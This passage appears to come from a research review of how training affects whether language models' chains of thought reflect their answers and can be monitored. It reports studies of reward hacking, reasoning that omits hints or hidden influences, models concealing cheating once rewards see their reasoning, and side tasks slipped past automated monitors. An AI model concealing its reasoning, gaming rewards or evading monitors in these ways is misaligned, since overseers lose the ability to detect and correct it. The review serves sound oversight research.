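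Lee and colleagues have the most direct evidence. In their training data, the answer appeared in the first 20% of the reasoning in 47.4% of traces written towards a known answer and 26.6% of those written without knowing it. The difference carried over to the student models on new problems, which came without answers. The student trained on backward rationales stated its final answer early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on the other traces.

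Early answers also seem to cause much of the harm. The researchers trained a model only on the 438 backward rationales that stated the answer early, and it scored 64.2%. After they deleted the single line in each that first gave the answer, the score rose to 88.8%. Training on blind reasoning for the same problems gave 94.0%.

The reasoning term of the loss helps explain this. If a rationale gives the answer in its second line, the student is trained to produce it there, with almost no working to go on. On hard problems, this in effect trains the student to guess, and the rest of the rationale trains it to defend the guess. Consistent with this, the backward-trained student stated its answer early in 74% of the cases it got wrong and 45% of those it got right.

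This doesn't establish that the student's answer was fixed before it wrote the derivation. The student might name a candidate early and still base its final answer on the work that follows. The difference in early naming is also modest. It shrank to between 2 and 4 points when the researchers looked at a fixed number of characters instead of a fraction of the text, on problems that both students and the original model solved. Settling the question would require changing a step after the first mention of the answer and checking whether the final answer changed, which neither Lee and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues did. If the student is justifying a guess, its final answer might depend on the line that states the guess but hardly at all on the derivation. An editing test that changed the whole text at once would miss this.

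### What follows for monitoring

Peng and colleagues measured anchoring in the training text and the students' scores on tasks. They did not edit the students' reasoning or give it to a monitor, and they say their method does not guarantee faithful reasoning. For auditors of training data, their results do show that searching for the answer, or for words like "hint", is a poor way to find backward rationales, because a model can avoid these words while the answer still guides what it writes.

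When probabilistic anchoring is low, the reasoning reveals less about the answer. A monitor then has less information, and the student gains less from using the text, so reducing anchoring does not necessarily make a model easier to monitor.

The SCOTT experiments support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues increased the known answer's influence on the rationales by favouring words that were more likely given the right answer than given a wrong answer or none. The share of rationales that supported the answer rose from 48% to as much as 63%. Students trained on these rationales relied more on their own reasoning, losing more accuracy when the researchers randomly replaced half its tokens. Their reasoning was also generally more useful to a second model that tried to predict their answers. However, these were small students answering commonsense questions, and predicting an answer is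 easier than detecting misconduct, especially if the text names the answer.

A monitor may still miss the real reason for an answer. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model could choose an answer because of a bias and then write an unbiased rationale for it.

Rationales written from a known answer may also lose signs of doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 mathematics problems with and without a full solution in its prompt. With the solution, its use of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. Much of the drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per token also fell by about two thirds. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution cut its AIME 2024 score from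 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on responses written without it left the score at 51.0%. A model trained on such confident text could give a monitor less warning that it is guessing, although Kim, Luo and colleagues did not test a monitor.

Lee and colleagues' two students would suit such a test well, because they learned from the same problems and the same model, and every training answer was correct. If a planted hint changed both students' answers equally often, but a monitor detected the hint's influence less often in the backward-trained student, that would be good evidence that training on backward rationales makes a model harder to oversee.

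## Reinforcement learning that rewards the answer

When the reward in RL depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote before a correct answer. A model can therefore generate reasoning that does not support its answer and then learn from it.

### How the reward reaches the reasoning

GRPO, the RL method used in the maze experiments, has a model attempt the same problem several times and then compares the attempts. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

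advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 6 of 10 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. In simplified form, the update therefore splits into a reasoning term and an answer term, just as the SFT loss does:

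update = advantage × [∇ log p(C | X) + ∇ log p(A | X, C)]

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make that text more likely, and a negative advantage reverses that direction.

In the pen problem, suppose the model writes "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6" and then answers £8, which earns the full reward. The reasoning term makes the bad multiplication more likely, and the answer term teaches the model to answer £8 after working out 6. If the model instead answers £6, the penalty discourages both the bad multiplication and giving the answer it has just worked out. Rewarding only the answer can therefore weaken the answer's reliance on the reasoning when a model often gets the right answer despite bad reasoning.

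Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such rewards nevertheless favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With many attempts per problem, the average advantages are

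sound: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average. If half the attempts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the averages are +0.61 and −0.61.

This pressure almost disappears on questions that the model can answer without its reasoning. If α is 0.98 and β is 0.96, the averages shrink to +0.06 and −0.06. The theorem also treats all unsound reasoning as one group. In the example with α at 0.9, one kind of unsound reasoning might reach the right answer 95% of the time, perhaps because the model uses it only when its first guess is good. Training would then reinforce that kind more strongly than sound reasoning.

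Rewarding only the answer gives a model more incentive to reason when guessing doesn't work. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a transformer must follow a chain of connected points to its end, which it can't do in a single step. Rewarding only the final token leads the transformer to reason step by step, but only with suitable training data.

### Right answers with wrong steps

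In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared rewarding answers with giving feedback on reasoning. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions to GSM8K problems, which counts as process feedback because the solutions supply every step. For the other version, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. This is a simple form of RL. STaR works the same way, except that it also generates rationales backward from known answers.

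The two versions had similar error rates on final answers, 22.3% for the one trained on human solutions and 23.5% for the one with answer-based training. But when people checked the steps behind right answers, they found mistakes in 11.4% of solutions from the version trained on human solutions and 19.8% from the other. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly worked out six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

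That answer follows from the written multiplication, so the example shows poor validity more than low reliance. The difference between the models is also uncertain, because the graders often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both graders marked gives 4.8% and 7.9%. Part of the gap may also come from the first model's training on human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues added answer-based RL to that model, its step error rate barely changed, from 11.4% to 12.1%, while its answer error rate fell to 20.2%.

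Uesato and colleagues got better steps by having a second model score the solutions during RL. They had trained this scorer only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Checking the steps was probably easier for the scorer than solving the problem itself. When the scorer supplied the reward, step errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that mathematics may be unusually favourable, since wrong steps rarely lead to right answers there. By contrast, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might earn high reward by manipulating people.

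More recent studies find that the problem persists in longer RL runs. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used another model to check attempts with right answers for invalid steps, and found such steps in 20–40% of these attempts across three models before further RL. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with invalid steps stayed near 30%. Penalising these attempts slowed progress at first but gave better results later, which suggests that flawed shortcuts help a weak model improve early in training and then limit its progress. The percentages are approximate because model judges can be too strict. Ding and colleagues saw several of them flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

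A constant 30% rate of flawed reasoning among right answers can be consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding, in their own tests, that RL made it easier to obtain attempts with both sound reasoning and right answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and the rate stays at 30%. Right answers with sound reasoning then double from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and those with flawed reasoning double from 12% to 24%. Training has improved the model's reasoning overall while also reinforcing a lot of flawed reasoning.

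Some rewarded answers are also partly luck. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, took attempts that had ended in the right answer, removed the last tenth of the reasoning and had the model finish again. On hard problems, continuations of the shortest attempts were right only 74% of the time. These attempts were the least dependable, so a bonus for brevity would tend to favour lucky guesses. A model also sometimes reasons well and then makes a bad final guess, and training then discourages the good reasoning.

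Rewarding one model for the average result of eight continuations, instead of the original result, raised its score on AIME 2026 from 91.5% to 95.4%. The continuations measure how reliably the reasoning so far leads to the right answer, but they don't show whether the model used that reasoning, since a model could rely completely on an inconclusive argument and still guess the last step.

### Whether the answer still depends on the text

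Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured reliance before and after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the result. To test reliance, they cut off the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability of the model's original answer:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability after the first k tokens, p_T is the probability after all T, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. A score near zero means the answer was about as likely at the start as at the end. They also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient on its own. They deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model twice, once with the puzzle and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model's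 two answers matched.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 puzzles had a causal importance below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as the model trained to reason, scoring five points higher on average. On the other puzzles, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

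These results are close to what the loss argument predicts for questions a model can answer directly. RL had improved the direct answers, so the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, and the reasoning became vague. On a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model began writing general plans without listing the intermediate grids. But low causal importance doesn't always mean decoupling, because a model that writes its answer in the first line and then copies it would also score low.

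A more extreme failure is reasoning that points to one answer while the model gives another. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced this failure with rewards that were always correct. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with the right answer always at option A, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or just by choosing A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled and counted cases where the reasoning reached the right number but the model chose a wrong option. The table compares models trained with shuffled options and models trained with the answer always at A.

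| Model | Number check, shuffled | Number check, always A | Model judge, shuffled | Model judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The number check uses only the last number in the reasoning, so it can miss a correct result that appears earlier. The judge can be too lenient. The two methods give very different results for the 3-billion-parameter model, but both show a large increase.

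The habit of choosing A also appeared outside mathematics. The smallest model in the table chose A on 72–80% of questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 24–32% after training with shuffled options. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options removed the habit in some models, but two of this model's three runs still chose A about 84% of the time on MMLU. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the habit, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not.

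The training schedule probably made this outcome easier to reach. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. They could have learned to choose A before their reasoning could affect the choice. A monitor that reads only the reasoning will predict the wrong choice, while one that also has the answer will detect the contradiction.

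### Leaving out the hint

In 2025, Anthropic published an early measurement of how often reasoning models' chains of thought mention a hint that influenced the answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The researchers expected RL on hard mathematics and coding problems to help, because a model that needs its reasoning more might also report more in it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards for correct answers. The rate at which it mentioned hints first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on the GPQA science questions, relative to the starting rates. The rates then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

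In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, regardless of its explanation. The model learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote an argument for the wrong option. This resembles working backwards from a known answer to write a rationale, except that nobody asked the model to do so.

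Anthropic notes that these were artificial multiple-choice tests and that the models didn't need a chain of thought to follow the hints. On harder tasks, it might be difficult for a model to avoid writing down what it is doing. The results are therefore evidence that monitors can miss small influences on an answer, but much weaker evidence that they would miss long plans.

### When RL makes monitoring easier

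Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability during RL runs with different kinds of training data. They used Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, both of which already wrote long chains of thought. The data covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where a program checks whether a reply meets stated requirements. The reward depended on task success and format, not on how informative the reasoning was.

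A third model read the reasoning and judged whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. The researchers scored these judgments with g-mean², which Guan and colleagues introduced. The table gives average gains for the two models on science, code and general questions. "Early" is the best improvement in the first 300 steps, and "late" is the further change from that peak over the next 500.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
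|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability usually rose quickly and then levelled off, much as the rate of mentioning hints did in Anthropic's experiments. Training on varied data and instruction following raised it most. Adding 600 steps of instruction following after 600 steps on the other data gave the highest peaks, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the DeepSeek model, although these runs were longer and so had more chances to reach a high score. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it harder to monitor on code. The early figures also overstate what a developer would get by stopping at an arbitrary step, because they take the best point in each run.

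Monitorability rose with performance on some tests but moved in the opposite direction on others. When the DeepSeek model was trained on mathematics data, its average monitorability score was 0.21 with hard problems and 0.39 with easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved too few of the hard problems to learn much, and its accuracy was also lower after training on them.

They also measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. When monitorability was higher, both the reasoning and the answer tended to attend more to the prompt, and the answer often attended less to the reasoning. This counts against treating monitorability as a measure of how much the answer relies on the reasoning. In a hint test, the evidence the monitor needs comes from the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention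 the hint in its reasoning and still take its answer straight from the hint, as happened with the answer key in the pen example.

But attention is only a rough guide to reliance. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed too. On most tasks, the versions of Qwen3-4B that were easier to monitor also changed their answers to match the altered conclusion more often, though the relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model. So reliance and monitorability can rise together during RL even as attention to the reasoning falls. However, the test altered only the conclusion, and a model's answer could match that without relying on any of the earlier steps.

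### Rewards for more than a right answer

Developers often also reward other things, such as short reasoning or a harmless reply. In 2026, researchers proposed a way to predict which combinations of rewards will make a model harder to monitor. They separate the reward for the output from any reward for the text of the chain of thought, then check whether the highest-scoring text could accurately describe the computation that earns the output reward.

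If a model earns more by cheating on coding tests but loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the two rewards conflict, and the framework predicts that monitorability will fall. If the extra reward is instead for writing in capital letters, the model can still state its plans openly, so the rewards are unrelated and monitoring should not suffer. A reward for logically sound steps is aligned with a reward for right answers and should help monitoring.

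The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a monitor looked for signs that a model was planting a backdoor in code. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they agreed or were unrelated. A length penalty on the coin task counted as a conflict because it led the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous to interpret. Models also learned less easily from conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments showed no damage.

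The framework does little to explain decoupling that arises when only the answer is rewarded. Without a reward on the reasoning, there is nothing to conflict with the answer reward. The framework also assumes that the model starts out reasoning openly and does the important computation in its text, but on many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues studied, the model did not need that text.

RL can lead a model to leave things out of its reasoning even when the reward depends only on the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to keep something out of its output may also start to leave it out of its reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so if reasoning that omits a topic tends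 to lead to outputs that omit it, RL will reinforce that reasoning.

Drori and colleagues tested this on three tasks: one where the model could succeed only by reading the answer from a file, one in algebra and one with hints. In each, they rewarded success and penalised outputs that revealed a particular part of how the model had succeeded. The models still succeeded, but they also mentioned that part less often in their reasoning, even though the researchers had not scored the reasoning. Drori and colleagues point out that the models could complete the tasks without writing the missing text, so the results fit with earlier findings that models have difficulty hiding reasoning they need for a task.

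One remedy is to have separate models write the reasoning and the output. Another is to remove the part of the update that credits the reasoning for how the output looks. Used together, they restored all or most of the missing text in two of the tasks with little loss of performance, but on the hint task the model's reward fell almost to zero.

When a model's output depends on its reasoning, a penalty on the output can also put pressure on the reasoning, so this reliance may not guarantee monitorability. If the output ignored the reasoning completely, the penalty could not affect the reasoning in this way. A reward for correct answers alone contains no such penalty, but developers who also grade replies for tone or safety may introduce one.

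### How this differs from training on mismatched pairs

In both RL and SFT, training on the final answer pushes the model to ignore bad reasoning when the prompt alone is enough to find the answer. The two methods also overlap, since the answer-based RL method that Uesato and colleagues tested is repeated SFT on the model's own successes.

In SFT on swapped traces, the reasoning term teaches the model to write the swapped text whether or not it helps. In RL, which compares attempts, the term makes reasoning that helps more likely and reasoning that leads to wrong answers less likely. A calculation about a train would persist in RL on the pen problem only if it didn't harm the answer. RL also trains on reasoning the model wrote itself, and a model that bases its answers on its reasoning will seldom produce an obvious mismatch between the two. RL should therefore usually put less pressure on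 the model to decouple its answers from its reasoning than a dataset where every trace is wrong.

But RL has its own dangers. A model in RL can discover new shortcuts and practise them, whereas a fixed dataset of mismatched pairs contains only the shortcuts someone put there. RL and model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

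The model's reasoning before RL seems to strongly affect whether its reasoning supports its answers afterward. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, puzzles on which the reasoning was causally important and sufficient before RL tended to stay that way. The researchers then chose eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero. Before starting RL on these, they fine-tuned the model on a small number of worked explanations from a stronger model, with the final answers left out. Without these examples, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 examples, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65, and accuracy was also higher. The examples may have worked by teaching the model a method it could carry out in writing, which would make the text useful for reaching the answer.

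Yu and colleagues did not try the reverse, starting RL from a model fine-tuned on mismatched explanations. The maze models trained on swapped traces never learned to produce valid ones under RL, but they could find paths without them. On a puzzle that a language model can't solve directly, rewarding the answer might make its reasoning support its answers again, because the model would need that reasoning to get the reward.

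## What developers disclose and what tests across training stages show

In most experiments so far, researchers built or altered the training data themselves. For widely used models, outsiders depend on what developers publish about training and on tests of the models. The published training recipes include several steps where examples whose reasoning does not support the answer could enter the data, but they don't report how many such examples there are.

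### Where mismatched pairs can enter

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in four stages. It began with SFT on long chains of thought, which it prepared by processing and filtering R1-Zero's output to make it easy to read. It then ran RL on problems with checkable answers, rewarding accuracy and reasoning that stayed in one language. Next it sampled new solutions, dropped those whose chains of thought mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used a selection of the rest for more SFT. Finally, it ran RL on both reasoning problems and general requests.

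These filters mostly concern the form of the reasoning, so a tidy trace with a wrong step and a right answer could pass them. Editing for readability could also create a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model writes "4 × 3 = 14", notices the mistake a few lines later and finishes with £8. If an editor cuts the correction as clutter, the remaining reasoning leads to £6, but the answer is still £8.

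Alibaba's Qwen team applied stricter filters to the first reasoning examples for Qwen3. It excluded traces that showed guesswork, were inconsistent with the final answer, or contained incomprehensible text. The consistency filter directly guards against mismatched pairs and should catch the edited pen example. It offers little protection against rationales written backwards from a known answer, because these are written to agree with it. It would also miss the solution in which Uesato and colleagues' model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", since the right answer followed from that line.

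Excluding guesswork from training data can also make a model harder to monitor. Suppose a model gets 100 problems right, 20 of them by guessing, and admits the guess in 10 of those. A filter that drops every admitted guess leaves 90 examples, including 10 in which the model presents a guess as a conclusion. The filter has halved the number of guesses, but it has also removed every example in which the model told the reader it was guessing.

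Qwen3's third training stage used SFT to teach the model to answer without a chain of thought when the prompt contains a particular tag. These examples contain no reasoning, so they aren't mismatched pairs, but they do train the model to go straight from prompt to answer. The loss argument implies that the better the model gets at this, the less its reasoning can contribute. The model may learn to answer directly only when it sees the tag. In Xin's box test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can answer with or without reasoning still followed at least 97% of the edits to its reasoning.

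Developers also pass reasoning from one generation of models to the next. Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic used supervised learning on transcripts from its earlier models. Those models had been trained in a similar way on still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the chain of thought also screened some of the transcripts. If such a filter rejects reasoning that mentions cheating but misses the cheating itself, it removes only the cases that the reasoning discloses, as the guesswork filter does. Whether this happened at Anthropic depends on what the filters removed.

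In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research offers a related guess that it considers plausible. The examples first used to teach a model to reason may include some whose chain of thought leaves out thinking the writer clearly did, and the new model may learn to leave things out more generally. If so, checking each written step would not find the problem, because those steps could all be correct and the missing one could be what a monitor needs.

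### When the reward can see the reasoning

Anthropic has also disclosed a technical error that let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The error was confined to office tasks, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Training on mismatched pairs can teach a model to stop using its reasoning. A different problem arises when the reward depends on the reasoning, because training can then change what the model writes even if every trace supports its answer. Suppose the model solving the pen problem has an answer key in view and writes "The key says 8, so I'll go with that." If the reward model gives this attempt a low score because of that sentence, training favours attempts that say "4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8" and give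 the same answer. The new trace is valid and matches the answer, but a monitor can no longer tell that the model used the key.

Google measured this effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training put pressure on the chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so giving the reward access to the reasoning probably caused the change.

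The effect of the exposure on Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. When its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, performance did not drop, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But a paraphrase test can't detect omissions, which increased in Google's run.

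Mythos Preview was somewhat better at keeping secrets than previous models. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task unnoticed, its success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought was about 3.8%, up from about 0% for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that this model had also become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. The error affected both models, but the improvement could be because both were more capable than their predecessors.

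OpenAI has disclosed that it also accidentally graded reasoning during RL for several GPT-5 series models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

Some developers grade reasoning on purpose. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used reward models to score both the reasoning and the output for harmlessness, but only the output for helpfulness. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. The reward model turned out to favour length, and MiniMax had to keep correcting it as M1 exploited this bias.

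Redwood proposes a simple check for accidental exposure of the chain of thought to the reward. The developer changes the chain of thought in a sample of training episodes, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the reward changes. This would not find reasoning that fails to support the final answer, because a reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning passes the check whether the reasoning is sound, irrelevant or contradictory.

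Redwood thinks Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, but it guesses that the accidents are not the main reason. It puts more weight on Claude's weak separation between thinking and output. When that separation is weak, habits a model learned for its output may carry over into its reasoning, as Drori and colleagues found in their experiments.

### One model at four stages

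Testing successive checkpoints (saved versions) of a model can show at which training stage its reasoning changes. Dhoot tested four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, saved after pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RL with checkable answers. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred response in a pair over the rejected one.

Dhoot chose 100 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In the main test, the prompt hinted at a wrong answer by including a block of data about the question, which listed that answer as the key and gave a "success rate" of 0.73. Each checkpoint attempted each question 20 times. When a checkpoint gave the hinted answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought revealed the hint's influence.

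The pretrained model followed the hint in about 10% of attempts. After SFT, that rate nearly doubled, but when the model followed the hint, it concealed the hint's influence only 43% of the time, the lowest share at any stage. DPO slightly reduced hint-following and raised concealment back above 50%. RL reduced hint-following a little further and left concealment about the same.

The pretrained model had the highest concealment rate, but this rate is a poor measure of its openness. In 85% of the concealing responses, it wrote at great length without discussing the hint, often repeatedly restating the question. In most of the others, it gave the answer before the reasoning or wrote no reasoning.

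Silent hint use may have been about as common after SFT as before, even though the concealment rate fell, because that rate covers only the attempts in which the model followed the hint. After SFT, the model followed the hint in slightly under 20% of attempts and concealed it in 43% of those, or about 8% of all attempts. The pretrained model followed the hint in about 10% of attempts and concealed it in more than half of those, or between 5% and 10% of all attempts. A monitor that caught the model following a hint would still have found an explanation in the text more often after SFT.

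The transcripts show a change in how the reasoning related to the answer. After SFT, the most common pattern, in 49% of cases, was for the model to derive the right answer, point out that the key disagreed and reluctantly give the key's answer. The derivation didn't support the answer, but a reader could see exactly what had happened. After DPO, this open doubt disappeared. In 42% of cases the model changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered some other step so that the hinted answer seemed to follow. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question to justify that answer. (Some responses did both.)

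A filter like Qwen3's would probably remove many of the SFT checkpoint's responses, because their reasoning leads to a different answer from the one given. It could keep the DPO checkpoint's responses, which are more consistent but less honest about the hint. Consistency between reasoning and answer is therefore a poor proxy for monitorability when selecting training data.

When the model followed the hint after RL, it appealed to other parts of the data block, such as the success rate, instead of citing the answer key in 72% of cases. A monitor that checks for any use of the planted data might still catch this, but one that checks only for mentions of the key would not.

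Dhoot also compared answers with and without a chain of thought. The differences were −0.08 for the pretrained model, −0.11 after SFT, +0.02 after DPO and −0.13 after RL. Dhoot labels these numbers as differences in unfaithfulness but interprets them as changes in hint-following. On that interpretation, reasoning helped the model resist the hint at every stage except DPO. The DPO difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that reasoning made the model more likely to follow the hint.

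A smaller test on 60 GPQA questions found a similar pattern, though with more noise. Testing checkpoints of one model holds its architecture and pretraining fixed, which comparisons between released models seldom do. But each stage brings new data and often a new training method, and builds on the earlier stages. The study therefore doesn't show whether DPO itself increased concealment or whether the responses that OLMo-3's developers preferred did. Dhoot also didn't look for mismatched pairs in the SFT data.

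### Reasoning unseen and reasoning on request

OpenAI tracks two abilities as proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model performs without writing out a chain of thought (CoT), and CoT controllability is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. A model with high no-CoT capability needs its chain of thought for fewer tasks, and a highly controllable one may be able to leave out whatever would alert a monitor.

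Mismatched training could plausibly affect both a model's ability to work without reasoning and its ability to withhold information in what it writes. Training on swapped traces rewards the model for finding the answer directly, which gives it practice at the first. Training on rationales written under an instruction to hide the answer gives it examples of the second. But both abilities can also rise for unrelated reasons, and measuring them does not show what a model chooses to do.

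In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

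Larger models had more control over their reasoning, although the gains tapered off with size, and all models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that it was being monitored raised its controllability score slightly. During RL on mathematics, the score of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value. OpenAI considered the low scores good news but warned that it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay low.

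In November 2026, OpenAI reported less favourable results from its study of the model lifecycle. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity (better text prediction) after pretraining. RL and model-generated data could also increase controllability. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

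Differences in training data might explain why the two findings on RL seem to conflict. The model in the March result trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards it for following instructions about its reasoning. RL on a broad mix of tasks might reward more careful instruction-following, and some of that could carry over to the chain of thought. This explanation is only a possibility, but it would fit the results of Xiong and colleagues, who found that the effect of RL on monitorability depended heavily on the training data.

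*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with better pretraining can do more without written reasoning. By the loss argument, a mismatched dataset that did little harm to one generation of models could therefore do more harm to the next.

A small amount of fine-tuning can also increase controllability. In work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open models (8 billion to 120 billion parameters) on reasoning that followed instructions. To make the examples, he took reasoning each model had produced without an instruction and edited it to follow one, for example by putting it in capitals, deleting the commas or having another model translate it. After 240 examples, average controllability on OpenAI's test rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

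The training examples came from a separate test with different instructions, so the behaviour spread beyond what the models were trained on. The two tests overlap somewhat, and excluding the most similar type of instruction lowers the average gain from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks so little training probably brought out an ability the models already had, and warns that ordinary training could do the same by accident.

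The edits mainly changed the form of the reasoning, so these examples were not mismatched pairs. The experiment also didn't test whether the models became harder to monitor, but it does show that a few hundred edited traces can change how a model reasons on other tasks. Developers who tidy up traces before SFT edit many more than that, although they seldom pair the edits with explicit instructions. In one of the successes, the fine-tuned 120-billion-parameter model put "meow" between words as asked but did no coherent reasoning, which shows a limit to this kind of control.

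### GPT-6 Astra

These measures can change quickly. The chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra produces "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", and that it more often leaves the chain of thought empty or nearly empty.

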